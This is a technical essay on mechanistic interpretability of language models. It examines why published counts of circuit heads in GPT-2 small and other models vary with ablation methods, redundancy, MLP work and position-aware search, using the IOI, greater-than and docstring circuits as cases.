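Two attention heads each write 0 or 1, and the MLP computes "x or y" from these values, so the result is 0 only if both heads write 0. In the test, both write 1. Removing either head alone leaves the result at 1, so ablating single heads finds neither. Three other methods also missed at least one of the two heads. ACDC found one, because removing the first head it tested made the second essential, so the order of testing decides which head is kept. A method that ranks heads by gradients found neither, because a small change in either value has no effect on the result. A third method, which learns which nodes to keep, found one head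 and several unnecessary nodes.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of three kinds of connection: AND, OR and addition. Suppose a mechanism has four heads, where A and B work only together, either C or D is enough, and the model adds the results of the two pairs. Reproducing the model's output requires A, B and either C or D. Destroying both parts of the behaviour requires removing C, D and either A or B. Both methods count three of the four heads, but they select different sets.

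Chen and colleagues measure completeness with the second test, which checks whether removing the circuit from the model breaks the behaviour. This is less strict than Wang and colleagues' version, which has too many combinations to test in full.

To find redundant connections in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues ran each search twice, once by corrupting a normal run and once by restoring a corrupted one. Edges found only by corrupting should belong to AND connections, those found only by restoring to OR connections, and those found both ways to addition. On IOI, the OR connections almost always joined heads with the same role in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while AND connections usually joined heads with different roles. Removing one edge from an OR connection had little effect, as expected.

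This is good evidence that GPT-2 small has redundant heads, but it doesn't show how many. If one search returns a larger circuit than the other, the method misclassifies some additive edges as AND or OR. The proportions of the three edge types also depend on the algorithm. ACDC returned nearly equal numbers of each, while edge pruning, which trains a mask over all edges at once, returned far more additive edges. Chen and colleagues concede that adding the missing OR edges did not make their circuits more faithful, so a researcher who checks only faithfulness would see no reason to include them.

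### Self-repair without backup heads

In self-repair, the rest of a model makes up for an ablated part, as GPT-2 small does on IOI when it loses its name movers. But a small drop in the score doesn't show that backup heads have taken over. Part of the recovery on IOI comes from the negative name movers, which were already in the count, so their contribution is no reason to add more heads.

The score can also recover without any other head changing its output. Before GPT-2 converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by its standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $a$ be the removed head's contribution to the logit difference before this division, and $b$ the contribution of everything else. Removing the head changes the score as follows:

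$$\frac{a+b}{\sigma} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{b}{\sigma'}$$

If the residual stream has a smaller standard deviation $\sigma'$ without the head, dividing by $\sigma'$ makes every remaining contribution larger. Suppose the model scores 3.56, of which the head supplies 0.40, and removing the head reduces the standard deviation by 5%. The other contributions then rise from 3.16 to 3.33, so the score falls by 0.23 instead of 0.40. Rescaling alone has offset over 40% of the loss. A researcher who attributed this offset to backup heads would add heads to the circuit whose behavior had not changed.

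Rescaling should matter most under zero ablation, because mean and resample ablation replace the head's output with another. It can also make a head look more important than it is, because removing a head that partly cancels the rest of the stream increases the standard deviation. The total score can't separate these effects from a later head actually taking over the ablated head's role. To separate them, researchers have to measure each later head's output before the division, with and without the ablation. Even then, the later head may have been active all along, as Ahmad and colleagues argue.

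### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Because of redundancy, two researchers can use the same tests and find different circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many parts of this network could each do the whole computation without error. Each of these circuits also had several valid interpretations of what its neurons compute.

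Méloux and colleagues also found no unique answer when they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They tried two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, each in more than one place.

These networks consist only of MLPs, and "exclusive or" has just four combinations of inputs to get right. GPT-2 small has to handle thousands of different sentences, which should rule out many accidental matches. So a perfect score doesn't guarantee a unique circuit, but we can't tell from this result how many circuits would pass in a language model.

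Chen and colleagues ran each circuit search on GPT-2 small with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges found by edge pruning, two ordinary runs disagreed on about 90 more edges, on average, than two runs of the method that searches in both directions. For a gradient-based search, the gap was about five edges. They attribute the variation to OR connections, where the seed or the order of the search decides which alternative survives. They report only the gap between the methods, so the total disagreement is unknown. They also fixed the number of edges in advance, so the circuits contained different edges but were the same size. Two studies that report the same head count may likewise have found different heads.

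Méloux and colleagues discuss two main responses. Researchers could accept several explanations of the same behaviour, provided each one helps to predict or control the model. The behaviour would then have no single circuit size, because the acceptable circuits may differ in size. Researchers could also adopt stricter tests, which might leave fewer candidates, but the count would then depend on the choice of tests.

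### Reporting a curve instead of a number

The most promising way to make counts less arbitrary is to publish performance at every circuit size. Hsu and colleagues do this by ranking the heads, adding them one at a time and ablating all the others. They measure faithfulness as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the task score, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with all its heads ablated. The result is 0 with no heads and 1 when the circuit scores the same as the model. Readers can apply their own cut-off, and they can see whether a few heads do most of the work or whether performance improves slowly as more are added.

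A curve removes the need for a single threshold, but it still depends on how the heads are ranked. On all three tasks, circuits built from Hsu and colleagues' ranking reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than circuits built from a gradient-based ranking. The circuits found by hand did better than both at the same size, so neither curve shows the smallest number of heads that would suffice. Finding the best possible set would take an enormous search, because there are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads from 144.

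The curve also depends on the type of ablation. With zero ablation, Hsu and colleagues' circuits were less faithful on the docstring and date tasks and about equally faithful on IOI. Researchers could draw one curve for each type, but they would then have several head counts for the same level of performance.

Faithfulness does not always rise smoothly as a circuit grows. A circuit can score higher than the full model if it includes heads that help performance and leaves out heads that hurt it. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which uses units finer than heads, reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit, where 1 would match the full model. Lowering the threshold to admit more units brought such scores towards 1, but slowly and unevenly.

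In Wang and colleagues' work on indirect object identification (IOI), a circuit of 13 heads scores close to the model. A circuit of 24 heads, which leaves out the negative name movers, scores above the model, and the full circuit of 26 heads scores below it. When the score rises and falls like this as heads are added, several different head counts can match the model equally well.

A faithfulness curve also hides redundancy. If either of two heads is enough, the curve stops rising after the first. Researchers can reveal the other head with a second curve, which plots how well the rest of the model performs as they remove the circuit's heads one by one, because performance falls only after both are gone. Chen and colleagues measured both faithfulness and the effect of removing the circuit at six sizes, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Their approach is close to using these two curves, but they counted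 edges instead of heads.

A curve for randomly chosen heads is useful too, because a large enough random circuit can perform well. Hsu and colleagues found that their circuits for IOI and the date task were more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits containing up to about 60% of the model's nodes. They drew only ten random samples, so these percentages are rough. High faithfulness is weak evidence for a particular list of heads once the list covers most of the model.

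Haklay and colleagues list published IOI circuits of 18 heads in GPT-2 small and 14 in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. Without curves for both models made with the same ablation, score and ranking method, we can't tell whether Pythia-160M uses fewer heads for the task or the researchers studying it stopped adding heads sooner.

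## The greater-than circuit and the work done by MLPs

Wang and colleagues' count of 26 heads for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small leaves out the MLPs, although the task depends on them. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) described another well-known circuit in the same model, which does include MLPs. It completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a year later than 1732. A few heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, and four MLPs compute which years come after it.

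### A task with many right answers

Hanna and colleagues filled a single template with 120 nouns that can have a duration, such as "war" or "dynasty", and with start years from the twelfth to the eighteenth century. The prompt gives the century of the end year, so the model only has to supply two digits. GPT-2's tokenizer splits most of these years into two tokens, such as "17" and "32", but keeps common ones such as 1700 whole. The researchers left out the years that stay whole, because the tokenizer never produces "17" followed by "00" in ordinary text.

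Any year from 33 to 99 is a valid answer to the example, so a logit difference between two tokens won't do. Writing $s$ for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability of the two-digit answer $y$, Hanna and colleagues used two scores:

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y>s} p_y - \sum_{y\le s} p_y, \qquad \text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{s+1} - p_{s-1}$$

A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect probability difference, because the start years stop at 98. Its cutoff sharpness would be zero for almost every sentence, so this second score tests whether the answer depends on the start year. Over 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Its most likely answer was always a valid year.

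### Tracing the start year

Hanna and colleagues found the circuit by path patching with a copy of each sentence in which the start year ends in 01. A component that normally raises the years after 32 then raises the years after 01 instead, and the model makes more errors.

Because the copy differs only in those two digits, the search can find only components that carry or use the start year. It would miss a head that detects that the sentence describes a span of time.

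Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, as Wang and colleagues had done, but tested the 12 MLPs as well as the 144 heads. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects. An MLP has no access to earlier positions, so a head has to bring the year to the last token. MLPs 10 and 11 depended mostly on the MLPs before them. MLP 9 depended on MLP 8 and head 9.1, and MLP 8 depended on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. The circuit therefore has seven heads and four MLPs. The researchers used heatmaps to judge which effects were large enough and gave no numerical threshold.

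They then ran the model on the 01 sentences and supplied the real start year only through the circuit. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original (the rounded figures give 89.0%). Cutoff sharpness was 8%, higher than in the full model. In the reverse test, the circuit received the 01 sentences and the rest of the model received the real ones. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, so the model put more probability on wrong years than on right ones.

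In the first test, the seven heads took their inputs from the normal run, so anything in earlier layers that prepares the year for them was still working. In an appendix, the researchers traced these inputs too and added heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and MLPs 0 to 3. This larger circuit has ten heads and eight MLPs and scores 71.5%. It is still incomplete, because they left the heads' queries on normal input and didn't trace what produces them.

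### What the heads copy and what the MLPs compute

The heads attend from the last token to the final two digits of the start year. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits, a technique called the logit lens, to see what the heads write at the last token. The heads raised the start year more than any other token in the vocabulary, which is a wrong answer because the war has to end in a later year.

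The MLPs turn this signal into a comparison. Hanna and colleagues patched the direct route from an MLP to the logits separately from its routes through later MLPs:

| MLP | What its output does to the logits | Fall in performance, direct route | Fall in performance, through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Follows the start year, with no split between earlier and later years | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Raises the years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
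| 10 | Raises the years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Raises roughly the first 50 years after the start year | Not reported | No such route |

The architecture doesn't require this division of labour. The OV half of a head could in principle work as a rough lookup table that turns "32" directly into higher scores for 33 to 99. Hanna and colleagues found that these heads only pass on the year in GPT-2 small, but they show logit-lens plots for just two of the seven heads.

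The researchers have weaker evidence for how the MLPs use the heads' outputs. The main directions of variation in those outputs arrange the years in order, which looks useful for comparing them, but removing those directions hardly changed performance. When the researchers erased all the start-year information that a linear method could extract from the outputs, the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The MLPs may be using the year in a form that this method doesn't remove, or the year may also reach them by another route.

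### Inside MLP 10

Hanna and colleagues looked more closely at MLP 10, which has 3,072 hidden values, or neurons. They patched each neuron's direct route to the logits and found that most had almost no effect. The few that matter can't do the comparison individually. Each neuron $n$ adds a fixed vector $v_n$ to the stream, scaled by its activation $a_n(s)$. If $u_y$ is the vector that reads off the logit of year $y$, and we ignore normalisation, the neuron's contribution is

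$$a_n(s)\,(v_n \cdot u_y)$$

The start year changes the size or sign of a neuron's contribution but not its pattern across the end years, so no single neuron can move the cutoff from 32 to 57. The fourth most important neuron raises late end years whatever the start year is. The tenth most important neuron lowers all end years when the start year is among roughly the last ten, where few correct answers remain.

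The outputs of the ten most important neurons add up to a rough version of greater-than, and those of the top 100 or 200 add up to a sharper one. The exact function can be written as a table with a row for each start year from 02 to 98, a column for each end year, and a 1 wherever the end year is later. So many neurons help because the table's 97 rows are linearly independent and each neuron can contribute only a table of rank one, so at least 97 neurons are needed to produce it exactly. An approximation is enough for the model, but counting only attention heads still leaves out a large amount of computation.

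### Seven heads or eight

The text of the original paper by Hanna and colleagues names seven heads in the circuit. Two later papers, one by Hsu and colleagues and one by Haklay and colleagues, attribute eight heads to it. The extra head in both is 6.1.

The original paper mentions heads 6.1 and 7.11 in an appendix, as two heads "not observed in our original circuit". They appear when the model continues a list of rising numbers such as "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17". The year-span circuit recovers only 67.8% of the model's performance on such lists, and adding both heads and MLP 7 raises this to 90.3%. Hsu and colleagues say they took all the heads that the original paper names, but that would also include 7.11. Neither later paper explains why it lists 6.1.

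Two head names are inconsistent even within the original paper. The text lists 7.10 and 8.11, but the captions of the attention and logit-lens plots give 7.11 and 8.10. The captions probably have the last digits swapped, because two other figures use 7.10 as a circuit head, the appendix describes 7.11 as outside the circuit, and both later papers list 7.10 and 8.11.

Including or omitting one head makes little difference to the explanation, but it matters when researchers check automated searches against the published list, as Hsu and colleagues did. Whether finding head 6.1 counts as correct depends on which list they use.

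Hsu and colleagues also kept every MLP running and scored 0.768 with the eight heads, compared with the original circuit's 0.727. They warn that their results and the original ones aren't directly comparable. Their table lists a score of −2.095 for the model without any heads, which must be an error, since a probability difference can't go below −1. The same number appears in their table for the docstring task. So their work doesn't show how badly GPT-2 small does on greater-than with its MLPs intact and its heads removed.

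### Counting weights instead of heads

Each head has 196,608 weights and each MLP has about 4.7 million, so the seven heads hold about 1.4 million weights and the four MLPs about 18.9 million. The heads make up about 7% of the circuit's weights and, as far as the logit lens shows, do none of the comparison. Their share is just under 8% if the circuit has eight heads, and 5% in the larger circuit of ten heads and eight MLPs.

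Measuring size by weights also reverses the comparison with IOI. The greater-than circuit has seven heads to the IOI circuit's 26, but about four times as many weights, mostly because it includes MLPs and the IOI circuit does not. If the IOI circuit included all the MLPs that the task depends on, it would probably have more weights than the greater-than circuit.

Counting weights overstates the work of the MLPs, because most neurons in MLP 10 contribute almost nothing directly. One neuron has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. If 200 neurons in each of the four MLPs were enough, which Hanna and colleagues didn't test, they would hold about 1.2 million weights, slightly fewer than the seven heads. The heads hold 7% of the circuit's weights when whole heads and whole MLPs are counted, but counting smaller units, such as neurons, could make the two shares about equal.

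### Arithmetic in larger models

Larger models divide the work of arithmetic in a similar way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, on short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They patched every head and MLP at each position. Very few heads mattered, and each copied information from one position, either a number or the operator, to the last token. The MLPs in the middle and late layers then produced the answer, which a simple classifier could read from the residual stream only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards. With everything else mean-ablated, the circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.96.

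Nikankin and colleagues then found that about 200 neurons in each MLP layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons for each operation. Many respond to a simple pattern. One is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within certain limits. No single pattern identifies 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but the small effects of many neurons on the logits combine to favor it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one such pattern. When they removed all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the prompts it applies to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points.

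A head count would miss most of the difference between the four arithmetic operations. Nikankin and colleagues describe one circuit of heads and MLPs for all four, but about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it, so the researchers treat the operations as having four separate circuits at the neuron level.

More recent work suggests a simpler mechanism for addition. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 in base ten and then converting 14 to February. The model adds the same way in other tasks, using features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) locates this mechanism in just 28 neurons of the layer 18 MLP. Some of the heuristics, such as checking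 whether a number is even, are also periodic, so the two accounts may partly describe the same neurons.

The gap between 28 neurons and 3,200 is much larger than any disagreement over how many heads are in the greater-than circuit. The two counts come from slightly different models and measure different things. Nikankin and colleagues kept 3,200 neurons, enough for the circuit to reproduce the model's answers. The smaller count includes only neurons whose outputs align with a representation of the sum that researchers had already located.

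More neurons don't necessarily mean better performance either. Llama3-8B's wrong answers had more matching heuristic neurons, on average, than its right ones, but the neurons' total effect in favor of the right answer was slightly weaker in those cases.

Small neuron circuits also exist outside arithmetic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agree with their subjects.

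### Head counts as a measure of routing

A defender of head counts can reply that the counts were meant to measure only how attention moves information between positions. Such a measure should leave out the greater-than comparison, which happens at a single position.

This defence holds when a study claims no more than that and its heads mostly copy. The arithmetic heads in Llama3-8B mostly copy, and so do the greater-than heads, judging by the two whose outputs Hanna and colleagues plotted. The IOI heads fit this description less well, because the name movers select between "Mary" and "John", which is the answer to the task. The 26 heads therefore help determine the answer as well as route information, so comparing 26 with seven doesn't compare routing alone.

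Even when heads only copy, several can make the same transfer, so the number of heads can differ from the number of transfers. All seven greater-than heads carry the same two digits from the same position to the same destination, and Haklay and colleagues put their eight heads in a single functional group. The prompt "226 − 68 =" needs at least three transfers, one for each number and one for the operator. A study of routing could list the source, destination and content of each transfer, and give the number of heads separately.

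Such a list would still depend on the replacement sentences. GPT-2 small uses the greater-than circuit on "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where it wrongly predicts later years, but it uses other heads and MLPs on "1732 is smaller than 17", where it repeats "32". Something in the wording must determine whether the circuit runs. Any head that carries this cue to the last token would behave the same way in the 01 sentences, so Hanna and colleagues' search would not count it.

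## The docstring circuit and heads used at several positions

The seven heads in the greater-than circuit all act only at the last token, so counting each head once for every position where it acts gives the same number as counting heads. The two counts differ in the docstring circuit, which Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak described in 2023, because one of its eight heads does different jobs at two positions in the prompt. Conmy and colleagues compared their automated searches with these eight heads. The circuit is in one of the small language models that Neel Nanda trained and released. The model has four attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs, so a count of its heads can't leave out any MLP work.

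### Three ways to complete a docstring

A docstring is a description that programmers write inside a Python function. In one common style, each argument has its own line, which starts with ":param" and the argument's name. The lines follow the order of the arguments in the function's definition. If the definition lists "load, size, files, last" and the docstring has already described "load" and "size", the name after the next ":param" should be "files". The model predicts the right name about 75% of the time. Heimersheim and Janiak found the task by searching for Python code that this model predicted much better than a similar model with three layers.

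The model could predict "files" in several ways. It could look up which name follows "size" in the definition. It could also count that this is the third ":param" and take the third name, or exclude the names already described and take the first one remaining. Heimersheim and Janiak are fairly sure that the model uses at least the first two methods to some degree.

To study the first method alone, they added names to the definition. For example, if it reads "colour, shape, load, size, files, last", the third name is "load" and the first name not yet described is "colour", so only the first method gives "files". On such prompts the model was right 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The right name's logit was on average only 0.5 above that of the highest-scoring wrong name. The circuit they then described therefore covers only one of the model's methods, and completing ordinary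 docstrings may use more heads.

### Following the name through the prompt

Heimersheim and Janiak ran the model on 50 prompts and replaced head outputs with those from copies of the prompts that had some names changed. They changed the answer's name in the definition, then the names before it, then the names in the docstring. Each change revealed which heads carry information about the changed names.

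In the definition, the model has to record at "files" that the previous argument was "size". A comma separates the two names, and the information moves between them in two steps. Head 1.4 copies "size" from the previous token to the comma, and head 2.0 then copies that information from the comma to "files". Heimersheim and Janiak call both fuzzy previous-token heads because they spread their attention over the last few tokens.

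In the docstring, the model has to bring "size" to the last token, "param". Head 0.2 first records at "size" that the previous token was "param". Head 1.4 then acts a second time. It attends from the last "param" to "size", which followed an earlier "param", and copies it as an induction head does. Heimersheim and Janiak are less confident about head 0.2 than about the other heads.

After two layers, the last token therefore contains the information that the docstring has just described "size". A later step adds the information at "files" that "size" came before it. In the final layer, heads 3.0 and 3.6 match these two pieces of information and copy "files" to the output. However, both heads attend to all the names in the definition, and only about twice as much to the right one, which is consistent with the small logit difference.

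The longest chain runs from head 1.4 through 2.0 to the last layer's heads, so three layers should be enough. Heimersheim and Janiak later found that three-layer models with MLPs do the task well. This model therefore relies on a fourth attention layer that the task doesn't require, and we can learn little about how many heads the task requires by counting the ones this model uses.

### A head that measures position and a head that moves nothing

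The word "param" occurs twice before the last token, once in front of "load" and once in front of "size". A simple induction head would attend to both names equally, but head 1.4 attends more to "size". Position embeddings, the vectors that the model adds to each token at the start, seem to explain little of this difference, because it hardly changed when Heimersheim and Janiak swapped them between the two names.

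The position comes from head 0.4, which gets it from the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Head 0.4 gives roughly the same score to every token. If the scores were exactly equal, the attention weight that position $i$ puts on the first token would be

$$A_{i,1} = \frac{1}{i}$$

or 0.1 at the tenth token and 0.025 at the fortieth. The first token's share of the head's output shrinks as the text goes on, and a later head can use this share to tell which of two tokens came later. When the researchers swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at "load" and "size" in the docstring, head 1.4's preference reversed.

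Head 0.5 appears to be one of the most important heads in the circuit. Replacing its output changes the logit difference by up to 1.1, more than twice the model's average score. Yet when Heimersheim and Janiak forced every position to attend only to itself, the model lost less than 0.1. Under that restriction the head computes

$$h(x)_i = W_{OV}\, x_i$$

which is a fixed transformation of the token's own embedding. Head 0.5 is in the circuit because later heads expect the embedding in this transformed form, and it moves almost nothing between positions. In a model with MLPs, an MLP could do this kind of work and would drop out of a head count. The defence that head counts measure the routing of information therefore doesn't cover this circuit, where at least one head in eight does almost no routing.

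The eighth head, 1.2, attends to repeated argument names and slightly reduces the final heads' attention to names in the docstring, where those heads might otherwise pick up "size" as the answer. Its largest effect at any position is 0.20.

### Eight heads, nine or eleven

To test the circuit, Heimersheim and Janiak replaced the outputs of all other heads with outputs from altered prompts. They then added more heads to the circuit and, in a separate test, removed heads from the full model.

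| Heads left working | Number | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The eight heads described above | 8 | 42% |
| Those eight and 1.0 | 9 | 48% |
| Those nine, 0.1 and 2.3 | 11 | 58% |
| All except 0.0 and 2.2 | 30 | 72% |
| All | 32 | 56% |

Guessing gives 17% accuracy, so eight heads recover 25 of the 39 percentage points that the model gains over guessing, or 64%. Nine heads recover 79%, and eleven recover slightly more than all of it. The researchers could assign roles to eight heads and matched the model's accuracy with eleven. They don't explain what head 1.0 contributes, even though it adds six points on its own. Head 2.3 attends to all the names in the definition without singling out the right one.

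The model's own accuracy is also a questionable target. Removing heads 0.0 and 2.2 raises it from 56% to 72%, and Heimersheim and Janiak compare 2.2 to the negative name movers in the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). The eleven-head circuit, which includes neither head, looks complete when compared with the full model but falls 14 points short of the model without those two heads. Whether the circuit's size is eight, eleven or some larger number depends on how much performance a researcher asks for and whether heads that make the model worse count as part of the behaviour.

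The choice of altered prompts also affects which heads are found. The three main patching experiments missed heads 0.2 and 0.4 because they changed only the names. Head 0.2 carries the information that a token follows "param", and head 0.4 carries position, neither of which changes with the names. The researchers found head 0.2 with an extra experiment that changed "param" itself, and head 0.4 by asking why head 1.4 prefers the later name. An automated search that used only the three original changes would probably have missed both heads, which make up a quarter of the circuit.

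### Counting head 1.4 once or twice

Head 1.4 has the same weights at the comma and at the last "param", so the difference in its behaviour must come from its input. Heimersheim and Janiak tested this on short sequences made of a start token, a special token, three random words and the same special token again. When the special token was "param", the head attended from its second occurrence to the word after its first, as an induction head would. When it was a comma, the head attended to the comma itself and a few tokens back. When it was an ordinary word such as "lemon", the head attended only to the start token, which the researchers interpret as the head being inactive.

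The current token alone doesn't determine how head 1.4 behaves. If an equals sign comes before the second comma, as it does when an argument has a default value, the head seems to switch to induction there too. The two researchers later examined the head on text from the model's training data and found further behaviours.

A head count includes 1.4 once, while a count of head-position pairs includes it twice. Adding up the positions that Heimersheim and Janiak discuss gives a total for the circuit:

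| Head | Where it acts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | "size" in the docstring | 1 |
| 0.4 | "load" and "size" in the docstring | 2 |
| 0.5 | "size" and "files" in the definition, "size" in the docstring | 3 |
| 1.2 | "load" and "size" in the docstring, with separate effects at three names in the definition | 2–5 |
| 1.4 | The comma after "size", the last "param" | 2 |
| 2.0 | "files" in the definition | 1 |
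| 3.0, 3.6 | The last "param" | 2 |

The eight heads make 13 to 16 head-position pairs. Counting pairs separates the two functions of head 1.4, which a head count merges. But it also counts head 0.5 three times for applying one transformation to three tokens, so neither count gives the number of functions.

Even this range depends on how a researcher reads the original description. AutoCircuit, a software library from Miller and colleagues, includes a version of the circuit with positions. According to its documentation page, *Docstring official*, the original description does not specify some positions. In those cases, the library includes every position from the first of the relevant names in the definition to the last "param". If that stretch has 30 tokens, a single head adds 30 pairs.

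The 42% accuracy doesn't support any particular list of head-position pairs. Miller and colleagues point out that Heimersheim and Janiak used specific positions to find the heads but left the heads active at every position in the final test. When Miller and colleagues evaluated the circuit themselves, its low scores suggested that significant computation happens outside the specified positions.

Mixing the two units can also produce a wrong total. Head 1.4 appears twice in the docstring list that Hsu and colleagues used, probably because it has two roles.

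### The same 26 heads as 18% or 1.1%

The IOI circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues instead describe it as 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs. Each class of head in their circuit acts at one place: two heads at "went", seven at the second "John" and 17 at "to". The 26 heads therefore make 26 pairs, and the whole difference between the two percentages comes from the total. With $N$ tokens in the prompt,

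$$\frac{26}{144\,N} = 0.011 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \approx 16$$

This agrees with their 15 sentence templates, which range from about 14 to 20 tokens and average about 16.

The percentage of pairs in a circuit therefore depends on the length of the prompt. The same circuit makes up 1.3% of the pairs in a sentence of 14 tokens and 0.9% in one of 20. Adding 100 tokens of unrelated text before the shorter sentence would lower its share to 0.16%, although the model might find the name in the same way. Differences in this percentage between tasks partly reflect differences in prompt length.

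The number of pairs can also grow with the length of the function. Head 1.4 probably passes on an argument's name at many of the commas in a definition, although only one of those commas matters for a given answer. A researcher studying how the model completes every line of a docstring with ten arguments would have to include most of those commas, which would raise the number of pairs but leave the head count at eight.

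Listing pairs of heads and positions has the advantage of making a stricter claim than listing heads alone. It specifies that head 9.6 matters only at "to", rather than somewhere in the sentence. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the head's output at all other positions with an average.

That test works only if the token at each position plays the same role in every sentence. A head's average output at the seventh token is of little use if that token is a verb in some sentences and a comma in others. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged within each template, and chose names, places and objects that are all one token long. Hanna and colleagues used only one template in their study of greater-than.

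Ordinary text has no such alignment. A name may take up two tokens, an argument may have a default value, and one sentence may have a clause that another lacks. "The second occurrence of the repeated name" is still a meaningful position, but its index varies, and many sentences have no repeated name. Most automated searches avoid the problem by ignoring positions, so they include each connection at every position or at none.

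### Automated searches that keep positions apart

Ignoring positions can make a search choose the wrong connections, as Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, showed. They began with edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an edge from part $u$ to part $v$ without running a separate experiment for it:

$$g(e) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v M$$

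Here $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ are the outputs of $u$ on the normal and altered prompts, and the gradient measures how quickly the task score $M$ changes with the input to $v$. The usual method sums these estimates over all positions.

Adding an edge's scores across positions can go wrong in two ways. An edge that scores +5 at one position and −5 at another totals zero, so the search misses it. An edge that scores 2 at each of 14 positions totals 28 and outranks an edge that scores 10 at the one position where it matters. Haklay and colleagues measured both problems for IOI in GPT-2 small. When they prevented the cancellation, 17.1% of the edges in the top 1% changed, compared with only 3.9% when they repeated one method on different subsets of the data. For the second problem, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

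Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores an edge separately at each position. It also scores connections between positions, which the formula above can't do. For these, it replaces one query, key or value with the one from the altered prompt, recalculates the head's output, and estimates how much the changed output would affect the score. A circuit can then include the connection through which a head at "files" reads from the comma before it, without including everything else the head does.

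To handle prompts of varying length, the researchers divide each prompt into labelled spans, a division they call a schema. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", "war" fills the subject span, and in another prompt "Black Plague" fills the same span with more tokens. The method adds up the edge scores within each span, averages them over the prompts, and builds one circuit on the spans. To test the circuit on a prompt, it maps each span back to that prompt's tokens.

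With schemas, the size of a circuit depends on where someone draws the boundaries between spans. When Haklay and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write schemas, it put all four digits of the greater-than start year in one span. At small sizes, the resulting circuits were less faithful than those from a human-written schema, which separated the century from the last two digits. When Claude was also told which tokens influenced the studied model, it made the same separation, and the difference in faithfulness disappeared. The method still adds positive and negative scores within a span, so they can still cancel out in a long one.

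The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt. Sentences that begin "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary" therefore need separate schemas, unless both names share a span, in which case the search cannot distinguish between them. Schemas allow position-aware search on varied sentences with a common outline, but not on arbitrary text.

Haklay and colleagues compared circuits with and without positions on greater-than and IOI in GPT-2 small, and on IOI and a pronoun task in Llama-3-8B. They measured faithfulness as how often the circuit's most likely next token is the same as the model's, and plotted it against the number of edges. Circuits with positions reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes in all four comparisons. On greater-than, they matched the faithfulness of circuits without positions with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

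Part of this saving comes from how the researchers count edges. A circuit without positions has to include each edge at every token, so in greater-than prompts, which have 12 tokens, an edge that matters at only one token adds 12 to the size. The circuit with positions includes that edge once. Removing the other 11 copies makes the description more precise, but it doesn't necessarily remove any heads, because a head stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does at one position. The researchers don't report how many heads the two kinds of circuit contain.

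The graph they search also grows with the prompt. In GPT-2 small, it has about 593,000 edges for one type of IOI sentence, 18 times as many as the 32,923 in the graph without positions that Conmy and colleagues searched. In Llama-3-8B, it has about 25.7 million edges for the same type of sentence and 33.8 million for the longer prompts of the pronoun task.

The pronoun task also shows that a small circuit can behave differently from the full model. In one prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse because "she" has too many, and the model has to say who "she" is. Haklay and colleagues kept only prompts on which the model gave the stereotyped wrong answer, here the nurse. Small circuits often gave the right answer, and the bias returned as the circuits grew. The effect was especially strong in circuits with positions. The smallest circuit that solves the task would therefore be much smaller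 than the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's behavior.

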